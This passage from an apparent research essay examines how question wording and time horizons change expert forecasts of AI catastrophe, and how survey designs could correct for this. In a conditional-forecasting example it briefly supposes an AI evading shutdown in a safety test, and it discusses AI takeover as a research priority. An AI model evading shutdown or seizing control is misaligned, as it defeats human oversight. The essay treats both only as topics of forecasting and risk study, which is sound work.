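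The task also differed from the one experts usually face. Menon and Zhang told people when a harm would occur and measured how they felt about it, while the Forum and ESPAI named a period and asked respondents to judge what would happen in it. An expert whose feelings about a harm don't depend on its date could still give a different forecast when the form of the question changes, as the ESPAI respondents did.

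## Near-term and long-term priorities in AI safety and ethics research

Researchers have to choose what to work on, unlike people who only rank risks, such as those who ranked AI low over two years and high over ten in the Global Risks Report. They have long described this choice as one between "near-term" and "long-term" issues. If the time horizon of a question can distort a forecast, the horizons in these labels might also distort decisions about research.

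### What the two labels combine

Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, traced how earlier writers had used the labels "near-term" and "long-term". The first usually meant problems society already faced, such as biased algorithms, loss of privacy and accidents with self-driving cars. The second usually meant problems that would come with much more advanced AI, especially artificial general intelligence. By 2018 Seth Baum was describing two factions, "presentists" and "futurists", and looking for ways to reconcile them. Some presentists called the futurists' worries a distraction, while some futurists thought the problems they worried about were far more important than any others.

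Prunkl and Whittlestone argue that the labels "near-term" and "long-term" combine four separate differences. In one of their examples, injustice caused by algorithms already in use could make society more unequal for a very long time. The table applies the four differences to a version of this example, biased software that decides who gets a loan.

| Dimension | "Near-term" end | "Long-term" end | Biased lending software |
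|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Today's AI | Much more advanced AI | Today's AI |
| Impacts | Immediate | Far in the future | Refused loans now, less inherited wealth decades later |
| Certainty | Well understood | Speculative | The bias is measurable, but its lasting effects are uncertain |
| Extremity | Any scale | Very large | Small for one bank, possibly large if most banks use it |

The software has near-term capabilities but partly long-term impacts, so neither label fits. Capabilities and impacts are the only dimensions that concern time. Prunkl and Whittlestone treat certainty and extremity as reasons people choose a topic, and think the tension between those reasons may be the main division between the camps.

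Mixing up the dimensions can make people argue past each other, as when someone uses a forecast of when superhuman AI will arrive to answer a question about how dangerous it will be. In 2016, for example, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni cited a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon, and used it to dispute the philosopher Nick Bostrom's claim that such AI could threaten humanity. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument did not depend on superhuman AI being close.

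People can also disagree about priorities because they feel a special duty to those alive today or to the worst off, because they expect AI to progress slowly, or because they doubt that anyone can usefully prepare for systems that don't exist. None of these reasons depends on construal-level theory's claim that distant events feel more abstract.

### The case for each priority

People who prioritize present harms can identify victims and measure the harm. They also doubt that early work on catastrophe achieves much. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) argues that attention and money go to forms of governance that nobody can design until the dangerous system exists, while the public comes to believe it must tolerate present harms to avoid an apocalypse.

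The definition of AI safety can also influence the choice between near-term and long-term priorities. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) considers what would happen if the term meant only preventing catastrophes from future systems. Researchers working on present harms would then have to justify their work by showing that it also reduced the risk of some later catastrophe, and experts on those harms would have less say in political debates about safety. Companies could also talk about safety while resisting effective regulation.

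The case for starting early rests on the size of the possible loss. Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, defends the rule that the worse a potential failure is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. He uses the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned that cold weather could make its seals fail. Institutions can learn from repeated accidents with familiar technologies, but not from a catastrophe that kills everyone. Decisions made now may also limit the choices available later.

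Price suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one in 10 million flights, as a crude upper limit on an acceptable risk of extinction from AI. But a flight lasts only hours, and he does not say whether the limit for AI applies to a year or a century. Even the superforecasters' 0.38% chance of extinction by 2100 is far above the limit either way, since it works out at roughly one in 20,000 a year.

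That is a strong argument against ignoring the risk, but it doesn't show how much of a limited budget should go to the risk, or whether research now would reduce it. Price wants researchers to work on both kinds of harm together.

### How little the two fields work together

Work on present harms is mostly associated with AI ethics, and work on catastrophe with AI safety. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how often researchers in the two fields write papers together. They used keywords and a language model to find 6,442 relevant papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations were within a single field.

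The 83.1% figure seems to leave out the 51% of the 4,564 authors whose papers had keywords from both fields. The published percentages for safety, for ethics and for the whole network fit together exactly if every collaboration was between two safety authors, two ethics authors, or one of each. If the safety and ethics authors had paired up at random, about half of their collaborations would still have been within a field, so the separation is real, but the 83.1% figure exaggerates it.

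Roytburg and Miller also stress that the fields depend on a few well-connected people. The top 1% of authors were on 58% of the shortest chains of co-authors linking the fields. When the researchers shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 53%, so the divide between safety and ethics accounts for little of this dependence.

In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) looked beyond coauthorship to how far AI safety and AI ethics papers engage with each other's field. They used a language model to rate 3,555 papers, split almost evenly between the fields, and gave it the full text of nearly all of them. By this measure, 75% of ethics papers and 60% of safety papers did not refer to the other field at all. Most of the rest mentioned it only in passing, and 95.4% of all papers were classed as "disengaged". Only 59 papers both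 engaged with the other field's positions and connected its concerns with their own.

The counts for the rarer categories are less reliable. When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored a sample themselves, their agreement with the model was only 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement rose above 0.6 after they reconsidered their scores using the model's reasons.

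Neither study sorted papers by time horizon. About a fifth of the disengaged papers dealt with making AI systems robust, for example against deliberate attacks, which matters for today's systems too. Many of these authors may ignore the other field because they work on a different technical problem, regardless of their views on the long term.

### Does talk of catastrophe crowd out present harms?

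A UK House of Lords committee has said that exaggerated fears for human survival must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. The committee added that catastrophic risks could not be ruled out. In worrying about distraction, the committee assumes that concern is limited, so that more concern about one danger means less about another.

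Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether this is true of individuals. They ran three preregistered online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people. Study 1 had 3,000 American participants, Study 2 had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 had 4,800 Americans. Participants read five news headlines with short introductions about AI's threat to human existence, its immediate harms, or its benefits, except for a control group, which read none. In Study 1, participants rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes. Study 2 introduced separate ratings of how likely the outcomes were in the next ten years and how great their impact would be, and Study 3 used all three measures.

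| Effect of the existential-risk headlines on ratings | First measured | Study 3 |
|---|---:|---:|
| AI's capability of causing existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 (Study 1) | +0.25 |
| AI's capability of causing immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 (Study 1) | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | +0.36 (Study 2) | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | −0.42 (Study 2) | +0.11 |

The headlines made existential harm seem more possible but did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harm. Only the result in the last row fits the distraction claim. It narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests, and it did not reappear in the larger third study.

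Participants in every group of Study 3 thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones. The ten-year limit may have contributed to this, since someone who expects a catastrophe in 2060 should give it a low rating for the next ten years.

These results are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people stop caring about bias or misinformation. Funding and regulation work differently, because people can raise all their ratings at once, but money and legislators' time are limited. A foundation with $10 million that spends $4 million on preventing loss of control has $6 million left for everything else, however much its trustees worry about bias. A few officials or lobbyists can also change what legislators discuss even if public opinion stays the same. Fear of catastrophe could, however, increase the total budget enough that work on catastrophic risks and work on bias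 or misinformation both get more money.

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) found little evidence that concern about existential risk crowds out current problems in policy. California's governor signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes, but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. The Biden administration's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses. Organizations working on AI ethics continued to receive funding while discussion of extinction grew.

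These examples count against the claim that concern about catastrophe has taken over the agenda, but they can't show how much more attention present harms would have received if nobody had talked about extinction. Swoboda and colleagues accept that some trade-offs are possible. One of them, Risto Uuk, isn't neutral, because he works at the Future of Life Institute, which called for a six-month pause in AI development in 2023. A better test would compare how funders divided their money before and after attention to catastrophe rose, including some funders that the change barely affected.

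### An important problem, but not one for today?

ESPAI gave AI researchers a summary of Stuart Russell's argument that an advanced AI could do exactly what people tell it to do and still not give them what they want, then asked how valuable it is to work on this problem today. In 2023, 41% called it a very important problem and another 13% put it among the most important in the field. Most (57%) thought it was harder than other problems in AI. Yet Grace and colleagues report that respondents did not generally consider it more valuable to work on today than other problems.

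One possible explanation is that AI researchers discount distant harms, but they would have to discount them steeply. Respondents' combined forecast was a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence within 24 years. At 0.5% a year, the median rate of pure time preference among economists, a harm 24 years away keeps about 89% of its weight.

Tractability could explain more, because a problem may matter enormously and still be so hard that another year of work achieves little. But some researchers would start sooner on a hard problem because it takes longer to solve.

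Respondents may also have thought that later work would be better, since researchers will know more about advanced systems when they are closer to building them. People can now also argue that AI itself may do much of the research. But a comment on *Which questions can't we punt?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that futures in which such help doesn't arrive in time look considerably worse, so people may need to prepare for them specifically.

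The answers may not conflict. The question about importance mostly asked respondents to judge the problem by itself, while the question about value asked them to compare it with "other problems in AI". Someone who thinks AI researchers work on many very important problems could call this one very important but no more valuable than the rest.

Most respondents were probably not indifferent to safety, since in answer to another ESPAI question in 2023, 70% said that society should give AI safety research more priority, up from 49% in 2016. But the survey defined this research as any work aimed mainly at reducing risks from AI, which includes work on present harms, so these answers can't rule out discounting. ESPAI could separate the explanations by asking respondents why they gave their answer, or by asking a random half about the value of working on Russell's problem ten years from now.

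### How assumed dates shape research plans

Some recent research agendas state their assumptions about timing. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note by Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor, compares three futures in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. If the date is 2027, they favor detailed plans that use existing safety techniques. Outreach to students and support for junior politicians become more valuable if the date is 2035 or 2045, because those people would have time to gain influence. Building up AI safety research in China also looks better with a later date, partly because it takes years and partly because China is then more likely to be in the lead.

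A research agenda can depend more on how fast technology will change than on when the change will start. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) sets the direction for much of Forethought's work. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect very rapid technological change, such as a century's worth of progress in a decade, once AI can meaningfully replace human researchers. They think this would happen even if the computing power used for AI stopped growing in the near term. Moving the starting date by ten years would change how long people have to prepare, but not the main reason for preparing.

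In *Broad Timelines*, a March 2026 essay for Forethought, the philosopher Toby Ord plans around a wide range of dates. His median date for transformative AI is 2038, but his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years away. He estimates that a book takes about five years to write, publish and have an effect, and that there is a one-in-five chance of transformative AI arriving before then. The book can still be worth writing because it would probably come out in time, but someone who planned only for 2030 would never start it. Ord says the same of other slow work, such as founding a research field or completing a PhD.

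### When to plan for an early date

Researchers can have good reason to put most of their effort into preparing for powerful AI to arrive early, even if that is unlikely, when the work would reduce risk enough. Suppose there is a 20% chance that powerful AI arrives within five years. One project would cut the risk of catastrophe by 3 percentage points if it does, and another would cut the risk by half a point if it arrives later. The first project lowers the overall risk by 0.6 points (20% × 3) and the second by 0.4 (80% × 0.5), so the first is the better choice even though powerful AI will probably arrive later.

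The argument for preparing for an early date is stronger when mistakes can't be reversed. People who prepare too early can often do the remaining work later, but those who wait too long may have no second chance. However, as Forethought points out, postponing all the work meant for later dates has drawbacks. For example, a research field that should be large by 2045 may need its first students now.

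MacAskill and Taylor conclude that efforts to prevent an AI takeover probably achieve the most if AI research becomes fully automated in 2 to 10 years. They argue that researchers who can start immediately should focus on the earlier part of that range, and funders on the later part, because large sums take time to spend well. They use their own estimates and describe their note as rough, but their reasoning doesn't depend on how a survey question is worded.

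An early date is an artifact if a planner would drop it after seeing how the same experts answered an equivalent question. In ESPAI's 2023 round, the date for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence was 2040 among respondents who estimated years and 2057 among those who estimated probabilities. A 20-year research program that began in 2023 would finish three years after the first date and 14 years before the second. The wording also moved the median date for a 10% chance from five years away to ten, so it matters for hedging too.

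Reducing a forecast to a single year can also create a false deadline. Ord gives the example of Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo's most likely year for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance that it would arrive by then. His 80% interval extended beyond 2050. A plan that treats 2028 as the deadline would ignore most of his forecast.

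Researchers have shown that wording changes experts' timelines, and some safety agendas depend on timelines, but no study seems to have randomized the wording of a forecast and then measured which research people chose to do or fund. It is also unclear how the safety community currently divides its work among different timelines, and Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, suggests analyzing this. Ord suspects that the community may already be betting on an early date more than hedging would justify, but says he isn't sure.

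## Ways of asking that reduce horizon effects

Survey designers can reduce horizon effects by checking for contradictions while the expert is still there to resolve them, and by asking separately about things that a single question would mix together. They can't avoid the effects by finding a neutral wording, because nobody knows which wording best brings out what experts believe.

### Asking each expert both ways

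Adamczewski points out that ESPAI respondents entered three numbers and never saw the curve that researchers later fitted to those numbers. Each respondent also saw only one framing, so someone whose answers implied a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2040 never learned that the other framing might have led them to 2057.

A survey could instead give every expert both sets of questions, draw the two implied curves on one chart, and ask the expert to choose one or draw a third. Experts should be split at random so that half start with each framing, with unrelated questions between the two sets. The first answers still allow a clean comparison between groups, since nobody has seen the other wording yet.

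Nobody seems to have tried this with AI researchers. The closest experiment is in *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* (Zhu, Petrov and colleagues, 2024), where 1,147 people forecast quantities such as the dollar-ruble exchange rate. In one format, people divided 100% among ranges of values. In the other, which resembles ESPAI's fixed-probabilities framing, they gave the values that they thought the outcome had a 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% chance of not exceeding.

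People's accuracy was more stable when they named values for fixed probabilities, with a correlation of 0.58 between the first and last surveys, compared with 0.26 when they gave probabilities for fixed values. That stability makes good forecasters easier to identify, but it doesn't mean that asking for values gives more accurate dates for AI. The researchers also scored the two formats by different rules, and their simulations suggest that scores for probabilities bunch together when the outcome is unsurprising, which could explain part of the gap. Some people who named values gave incoherent answers, with a lower value for a higher percentage.

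Asking both ways roughly doubles the length of the question. An expert who sees 2040 and 2057 may also write 2048 just because it is halfway, without believing it. Researchers could test for this with questions that resolve within a year. If the reconciled forecasts are no more accurate than the average of each person's two answers, reconciling them isn't worth the experts' time.

### Several periods at once, with the yearly risk shown

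To make experts pay attention to the length of a period, a survey can ask about the periods ending in 2030, 2050 and 2100 on one screen and remind them that each period includes the earlier ones. It can then show them the yearly risk their answers imply. In the Indian survey of older people, a short explanation removed most errors about longer and shorter periods.

Experienced forecasters can make the same mistake when the periods appear in separate questions. Rose Hadshar, writing with FRI, reports a follow-up survey of participants in its 2022 tournament. One question was about "transformative AI" by 2070, defined as any scenario in which the world economy in some year is more than 15% larger than in any previous full year. Another was about the same growth by 2100 but did not mention AI.

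| Group | People | "Transformative AI" by 2070 | The same growth by 2100 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Superforecasters | 78 | 3.8% | 3% |
| All experts | 58 | 16% | 10% |
| AI experts | 23 | 15% | 5% |

Growth by 2100 includes growth by 2070, so the last column should be at least as high as the one before it. If every forecaster had answered consistently, the medians would also have been in the right order, so some of them must have contradicted themselves. The words "transformative AI" probably made a particular route to fast growth easy to imagine, much as naming a cause raised the extinction estimates in ESPAI. Seeing the two answers side by side would have exposed the contradiction.

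Showing several dates may itself influence the answers, however. Researchers who want to know whether experts would have noticed the period on their own still need a randomly assigned group that sees only one date.

Telling experts what yearly risk their answers imply could also push them towards a constant rate. Researchers should therefore state the implied risk for each year and ask whether the expert means it, without calling a rising or falling risk a mistake.

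### Conditioning on what AI can do

Experts often disagree about the risk of an outcome by a certain date because they disagree about how capable AI will be by then. Researchers can remove some of that disagreement by asking how likely the outcome is if AI passes a particular test.

METR and FRI tried this in a 2025 pilot, in which 8 experts in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters estimated the chance of a threefold acceleration in AI progress before 2029. The pilot measured progress by "effective compute", which counts both more computing power and better algorithms. A threefold acceleration meant that effective compute grew as much in some two-year period as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

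The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. When participants then assumed that tests had shown AI outperforming human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects, the medians were 20.5% and 18%, so the gap shrank from 12 percentage points to 2.5. Nearly all of the change came from the superforecasters, who apparently doubted that AI would be able to do such work in time. Someone who gave both of the superforecasters' median answers could put the chance of that test result at no more than about 44%, since 18% of anything higher would exceed 8%.

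Some conditions are more informative than others. Both groups thought they would learn little if AI outperformed people on RE-Bench, a set of research tasks that take about a day, because many of them already expected this by 2027.

Conditional questions also showed that experts and superforecasters disagreed about extreme events mainly for reasons other than timing. Participants estimated the chance of events such as a disaster on the scale of COVID or a doubling of world energy use in one year. The experts' medians were above 18% for every event, and the superforecasters' were below 0.5%. Assuming a threefold or even tenfold acceleration raised both groups' estimates but did not close the gap.

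With 18 participants, these medians could easily have come out differently, and METR calls the results only suggestive. Some participants also seem to have understood the acceleration differently, despite a careful definition. The questions still contained dates. Estimating the overall risk by 2029 requires asking separately how likely the test result is by then.

A later project was able to check whether people changed their minds once a real result arrived. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists about a randomized trial that tested whether AI chatbots help novices with laboratory work. The median forecaster expected 27% of the novices with chatbots to complete three core tasks, but only 5% did, slightly fewer than in the group without chatbots.

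Before seeing the trial's result, the median forecaster gave a 0.3% chance that people would cause a major disease outbreak in 2028. Afterwards the median was 0.2%. Of the 65 people who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it. When they considered a future trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with chatbots and 5% without, their median was 0.7%. Policymakers can use answers like these to learn in advance how worried the forecasters would be by a given result. The forecasts also became more alike, but participants had seen each other's answers as well as the trial's result, so either could be the reason.

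### Probability, severity, tractability and weight

Experts can give a harm a higher concern rating over a longer horizon because they think it is more likely, more severe, easier to prevent or more important. To find out which, researchers have to ask about each one separately. Risk analysts usually multiply probability by expected severity, as *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* explains, but that product doesn't show whether anyone can reduce the risk.

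In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) separated probability from severity in a survey of 272 AI experts. For each of 24 risks over the next five years, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Experts did this once assuming that current practices continue and once assuming that governments and companies take practical, affordable precautions.

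Experts gave "dangerous capabilities" and "competitive dynamics" the same average severity rating, 3.49 out of 5, but put the chance of catastrophe at 21.5% for the first and 16.6% for the second. The margins of error overlap, so this difference may not be real, but the average ratings alone would not have shown it.

Saeri and colleagues chose a five-year horizon because it was near enough for experts to use current trends and far enough for AI to change substantially. They used only that horizon, so the study can't show how a longer one would have changed the ranking. They also didn't ask how tractable each risk is, and they warn that their priorities reflect perceived danger, not the value of spending money on each risk.

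To measure tractability, researchers could ask experts how much an extra $100 million over five years would lower the probability of a given harm. To measure the weight experts give to timing, they could ask how much more it is worth paying to prevent a harm that is sure to happen at an earlier date than to prevent the same harm at a later one.

The main drawback of adding questions is the time they take to answer. Saeri and colleagues already asked so many questions that they did not split the 24 risks any further, and experts gave detailed ratings only for risks they knew about. Between 34 and 163 people rated each risk. A survey that added tractability, weight and a second horizon would have to cover far fewer risks.

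### Very small probabilities

Estimates for short horizons are often tiny, and the answer format matters most for tiny numbers. In a survey that FRI published in 2023, members of the public gave a median estimate of 5% for the chance of human extinction by 2100 when they answered in percentages. When they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw the odds of events such as a lightning strike, the median was 1 in 15 million. These figures appear in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, a 2025 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum.

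The two versions differed in both format (odds or percentages) and examples, so nobody can tell which mattered more. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of its tournament results, one reader suspected the examples, most of which were very unlikely events. Another thought the format would matter even without them, because people are used to seeing odds for lotteries and percentages for things like elections. Randomly assigning respondents to four groups could settle this, with each format paired with rare examples in one group and common examples in another.

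An FRI employee, commenting in a personal capacity, expected experts and superforecasters to be less affected than the public, because most experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but a reader replied that an effect a thousand times smaller would still change the estimates enormously.

One in a million is awkward to write as a percentage, so an odds scale would help with questions about the next few years. The survey could show each answer both ways, so someone who types 0.1% also sees "1 in 1,000". Any comparison events should range from a coin flip to something extremely rare, because listing only rare events pulls answers down.

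The survey should also give the probability of each comparison event over the same period as the question. One reader's proposed list put the lifetime chance of dying from lightning at 0.0003%, or about 1 in 330,000. Spread evenly over 80 years, that is about 1 in 7 million for a four-year period. An expert who compares the lifetime figure with the risk of extinction by 2030 is mixing two time horizons, which the survey should prevent.

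Experts can say whether an AI catastrophe is more or less likely than some other event, rather than giving a number. A comment on FRI's research plans, *Identify and validate better methods of eliciting low-probability forecasts*, recommends exploring such comparisons. It also suggests giving less weight to forecasters who handle small probabilities badly. That would require testing them on events with known odds, which takes more time but doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of AI.

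### Forecasts that nobody can score in time

*Improving judgments of existential risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposes also rewarding forecasters for predicting what other forecasters will say, to encourage more careful forecasts about dates as distant as 2100.

In reciprocal scoring, two skilled groups work separately, and each predicts the other's median answer. Closer predictions earn larger rewards. If members of each group expect the other to work hard and reason well, their best prediction of its answer is usually their own best estimate of the truth. Researchers can pay the rewards within weeks, even if the question is about the next century.

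Reciprocal scoring gives forecasters a reason to take more care, but it can't correct a mistake that both groups share because of the question's wording. If a list of years leads everyone to expect AI later, a forecaster who predicts the other group's late date will earn the reward.

The tournament offers little evidence on whether scoring people on how well they predict others' forecasts makes long-range forecasts more accurate. Participants who predicted others' forecasts best gave lower estimates of catastrophe and extinction from every source. They may have better judgment, or their views may be more typical, which would make other people easier for them to predict. FRI plans to compare these scores with the participants' accuracy as the questions for 2030 and 2050 resolve.

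A conditional tree links a distant forecast to events that people can check sooner. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) describe interviews with 21 AI experts and three superforecasters, aimed at finding events whose outcomes would change people's beliefs about AI risk. The interviews produced 75 forecasting questions.

Suppose an expert gives a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2100 and a 30% chance that an AI will evade shutdown in a safety test by 2030. The expert would raise the catastrophe estimate to 24% if an AI does evade shutdown and lower it to 4% if none does. These answers are consistent, because 0.3 × 24% + 0.7 × 4% = 10%. On average, the test result would move the estimate by 8.4 percentage points (0.3 × 14 + 0.7 × 6). An event with a 1% chance would move it by less than 0.3 points on average, even if the event would also raise the estimate to 24%.

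An expert who builds a tree has to explain how their beliefs about 2030 and 2100 are connected, and the tree gives researchers something to check in a few years. But the interviews take time, and there may be no very informative early events. One of the most informative events in FRI's debate between skeptics and concerned experts would have narrowed their disagreement by only about one percentage point.

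### A share of votes reported as a probability

LEAP, FRI's monthly expert panel, asked a question that other people's opinions would settle, and the results led to a public dispute. Panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030, then estimated what percentage of LEAP panelists would say at that time that each scenario best matched what had happened.

FRI first reported the answers as probabilities. In November 2025 it announced that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress and a 28% chance of slow progress. The essay on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that an expected share of votes is not a probability. A forecast that a candidate will get 55% of the vote, for example, doesn't mean the candidate has a 55% chance of winning.

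The two numbers can differ a lot. Suppose a panelist thinks rapid progress has a 10% chance. They expect 80% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% to choose it if it doesn't. On average, they expect 17% of the panel to choose it (0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 10%), well above the 10% chance they give to rapid progress.

One of the report's authors replied that predicting the panel's verdict made it possible to reward accuracy, since people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast progress was. The author also agreed to add that the chosen scenario was only the best match among three. By December 2, FRI had corrected the report and its announcement, which now stated that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

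The correction made the description accurate, but it couldn't recover what the panelists believed. Some may have given a probability without noticing that the question was about votes. Asking for both the probability of each scenario and the expected share of votes would have been better, because FRI could then have scored the votes and reported the probabilities.

Another objection in the essay was that even the slow scenario included a lot of progress, such as AI that could do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person around eight hours. This might lead panelists to expect faster progress. The report's author replied that "best matching" also covers slower progress, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened. Neither argument settles whether the scenarios influenced the answers. To test that, FRI would have to give a randomly chosen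 group a different set of scenarios.

### Structured group discussion

Experts sometimes disagree because they read a question differently. In a Delphi study, they answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and then answer again. Anonymity makes it easier for them to change their minds and harder for a famous colleague to dominate.

Saeri and colleagues collected three rounds of ratings from experts between September and November 2025. After each of the first two rounds, the experts saw charts of the ratings and other participants' written reasons. Of the 272 participants, 214 completed all three rounds, and they still disagreed sharply about the chance of catastrophe at the end. Since everyone received the feedback, the study can't show whether the feedback improved the ratings.

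Two other protocols include live discussion. In IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), experts make private estimates, discuss their differences, and then make second private estimates, which the organizers combine. In SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, a facilitator helps the group agree on what an impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion. The facilitator also shows the group the probability curve that its answers imply, whereas ESPAI respondents never saw the curves implied by theirs.

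No trials seem to have tested whether Delphi, IDEA or SHELF reduces horizon effects in questions about AI. FRI's tournament is a discouraging precedent for using discussion to bring experts' views closer together, because few participants changed their minds even though they could earn money by persuading others. The process was also demanding, and a reader of the announcement noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

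Discussing time horizons is more useful for finding misunderstandings than for reaching agreement. A group whose members all saw the same wording will probably not notice its effect. But if half gave probabilities and the other half gave dates, the conflict would come up as soon as they compared answers.

### A redesigned question about extinction

ESPAI's basic question about extinction had no time limit. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey at Harvard that adapted this question and had audience members choose from ranges of probability. The median answer fell in the 40% to 60% range, compared with 5% among ESPAI's AI researchers. Most of that difference may come from who attended, but such wide ranges would be useless for short horizons, where a change from 0.1% to 1% matters.

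A better version would let experts type any number. Suppose a survey at the end of 2026 defines an AI catastrophe as AI causing human extinction or permanently taking away humanity's control over its future. It could ask about timing in two ways:

- *Years given:* "What is the probability that an AI catastrophe will have happened by the end of 2036, 2056 and 2126? Each period includes the earlier ones."
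- *Probabilities given:* "Suppose an AI catastrophe does happen at some time. By the end of which year is there a 25%, 50% and 75% chance that it has already happened?"

The second version starts from the assumption that the catastrophe happens, because an expert who gives it an 8% chance overall could never name a year when the chance reaches 50%. The survey would then proceed in this order:

1. Everyone reads the definition and estimates the probability that an AI catastrophe will ever happen.
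2. A random half answers the version with years and the other half the version with probabilities. Nobody can go back and change these answers.
3. After some unrelated questions, everyone answers the other version.
4. Each expert sees both sets of answers together, with the yearly risks they imply in percentages and odds, and can revise them. The survey asks for a short reason.
5. Questions about test results, severity and tractability come last, so that they can't influence the forecast.

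Suppose an expert gives an 8% chance that a catastrophe will ever happen. With the years given, the expert answers 1% by 2036, 4% by 2056 and 6% by 2126. With the probabilities given, the expert names 2034, 2041 and 2060. Multiplying 25%, 50% and 75% by the overall 8% gives 2%, 4% and 6%, so the two sets can go in one table:

| Chance that a catastrophe has happened | Years given | Probabilities given |
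|---:|---:|---:|
| 2% | between 2036 and 2056 | 2034 |
| 4% | 2056 | 2041 |
| 6% | 2126 | 2060 |

These answers can't all be right, because the chance can't be 2% by 2034 and only 1% by 2036. The survey would point this out and show the expert that the first set implies a risk of about 1 in 1,000 a year until 2036, 1 in 650 a year for the next 20 years, and 1 in 3,300 a year for the 70 years after that. The expert could then consider whether they really think the yearly risk will fall by four-fifths after 2056.

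The expert might say yes, because by then people will either have learned to control AI or have already lost control. But they might also decide that 1% by 2036 was too low, and that their estimates for the early dates came from imagining only very fast progress. A revised answer of 2% by 2036, 5% by 2056 and 7% by 2126 would be coherent, and other people could examine the reason for it.

The published results should include the first answers as well as the revised ones. With invented numbers, a report might read: "The median expert gave a 4% chance by 2056 after comparing both sets of answers. The first answers were 3% when we gave the years and 5% when we gave the probabilities. The middle half of experts ranged from 0.5% to 12%." To get the 5%, the researchers would have to estimate each expert's probability for 2056 from the dates the expert named, so they should also publish how they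 did that.

Surveys should report the gap between framings separately from the disagreement between experts. Surveying more people would make both easier to measure but wouldn't eliminate either, and a single margin of error would hide which was larger. In Adamczewski's reanalysis of ESPAI, the median chance of full automation by 2048 was 20%, but the middle half of researchers ranged from 1% to 60%. Readers who see only the median might think that experts largely agree.

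This procedure would take too long to use for every question in a survey as large as ESPAI. It would make the most sense for the few forecasts that governments and funders use to set priorities.
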